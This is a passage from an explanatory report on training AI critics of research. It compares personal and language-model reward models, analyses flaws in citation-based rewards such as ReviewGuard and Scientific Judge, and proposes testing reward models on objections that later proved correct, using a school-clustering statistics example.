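| Source of the ratings used for training | Accuracy for PhD researcher 1 | Accuracy for PhD researcher 2 |
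|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

A personal reward model was only two to five percentage points better than one trained on the other human's ratings. The gap between the humans and the language models was much larger. That gap may matter more to a developer who replaces an expert panel with a language model, because the model's preferences can be quite different from those of any of the experts.

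Gu and colleagues also used the reward models to train idea generators. One of the two researchers preferred their own generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Both results favor the trained generators, but neither is clearly different from chance.

These experiments concern ideas and proposals, not criticisms of finished papers. People can legitimately prefer different research topics, and a tool that suggests ideas should probably reflect this. But when two researchers disagree about item 2, one of them is wrong. A set of personal critics would ensure that someone raises the objection, but it would also reproduce each researcher's errors, and someone would still have to decide which critic to believe.

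### Rewarding critics for later outcomes

Later events can sometimes show that the experts were wrong, so a developer could wait and reward the critic for predicting them. Of the remedies with published results here, this one has gone furthest with research critics. In ReviewGuard, the citation-trained critic built by Rasool and colleagues, a paper with $c$ citations has a target rating of $\hat{c} = \min(10,\ c/5)$, so 50 citations are enough for the maximum. The reward for a rating $r$ is

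$$R = 10 - 1.8\,|r-\hat{c}| + \text{bonus}$$

The bonus is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the critic rated it at least 7, and 0 otherwise. Rasool and colleagues keep the result between 1 and 14.

This formula doesn't use reviewers' opinions, so a critic can gain by recognising a good paper that reviewers rejected. For objections, though, the formula can be worse than following the experts. Suppose the reading app becomes popular and the flawed study gets 300 citations. A critic that notices the statistical error and rates the paper 3 gets the minimum reward of 1, while one that misses the error and rates it 9 gets 12.2. A sound paper that only five others cite has a target of 1, so a critic that rates it 8 also gets the minimum.

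On the 1,000 most cited accepted papers, ReviewGuard's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.43 with citations, compared with 0.18 for human reviewers. The difference is promising, and leniency cannot explain a better ranking. But the critic was trained with reinforcement learning on accepted papers, so its training data may have included some of these 1,000.

It is also unclear how much the citation reward added. On rejected papers that other venues later published, DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, reached 0.75, compared with 0.78 for ReviewGuard. Some of these papers became well known before the models' training ended, so the models may have partly memorized which ones succeeded.

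Citation counts also differ between fields, and Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that ReviewGuard's reward does not adjust for this. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by comparing papers from the same field and period. They built about 720,000 pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A model called Scientific Judge read the two titles and abstracts and received a reward of 1 if it picked the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

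With this training, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on new pairs from the same period. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. It also improved on pairs matched by author and institution, so it had learned more than which laboratories are famous.

The same training made the model better at predicting other measures of approval. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5% on pairs of papers with different ICLR review scores, and from 78.1% to 86.3% on pairs with different Altmetric scores, which measure online attention. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to judge research, and good papers may well score higher on all three measures. But the result also suggests that citations are a less independent check on reviewers than they seem. If the same fashions influence citations and reviews, a critic trained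 on citations will learn those fashions too.

Tong and colleagues used Scientific Judge as a reward model for a system that proposes research ideas. The judge does not write objections, and it could hardly learn to find errors from titles and abstracts. They point out that some important papers, especially unconventional ones, receive few citations at first. ReviewGuard counts citations over two years, so its reward would miss a paper that the field took ten years to appreciate.

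Outcomes that concern the objection itself would be more useful than citations. If a new trial that randomly assigned schools found no benefit from the reading app, it would support the critic's doubts about the original study but would not show which of them was right. A correction that reanalysed the data by school would be better evidence for item 2. Such outcomes are much rarer than citations and usually arrive too late to train a critic that people want to use now.

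### Testing rewards on objections that later proved right

Even a few known outcomes can be enough to test a reward model. Researchers could collect objections that most experts rejected but later evidence confirmed, then have the model judge them without that evidence. If it rejected most of them, a critic trained with it would learn not to make such objections.

The test would also need rejected objections that turned out to be wrong, preferably from the same fields and years. Otherwise, a reward model could score perfectly by accepting every objection. Comparing its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect objections would show whether it can distinguish the two, and the earlier example with 100 objections shows how large the difference has to be. A hundred objections of each kind would be a reasonable start. An acceptance rate near 50% would then have a standard error of about five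 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a reward model that accepts half of the correct objections from one that accepts a third.

Suitable cases would be hard to find. Famous cases would be over-represented, and a language model may already know how those disputes ended. Less famous cases from old review records, letters to journals and published corrections would be safer. The people who decide whether experts had rejected the objection should not know the outcome, because hindsight could influence them.

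Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making cases in which the answer follows from mathematics. For item 2, the relevant quantity is the share of the variation in pupils' gains that comes from differences between schools, $\rho$. With $m$ pupils per school, treating them as independent understates the variance of a school group's average gain by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 30 pupils per school and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 3.9, so the study's 120 pupils provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. If the app had no effect, a significance test designed to give a false positive in 5% of studies would give one in about 32%. Anyone can confirm this by simulating many such studies, so the check doesn't depend on what reading researchers think of the objection.

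If a reward model rejected item 2 when given the simulated data, it would be wrong for reasons no panel could dispute. The same approach would work for other statistical errors a field tolerates, and for mistakes in proofs or code. It would not work for item 1, because no calculation can show how much keener the volunteering teachers were.
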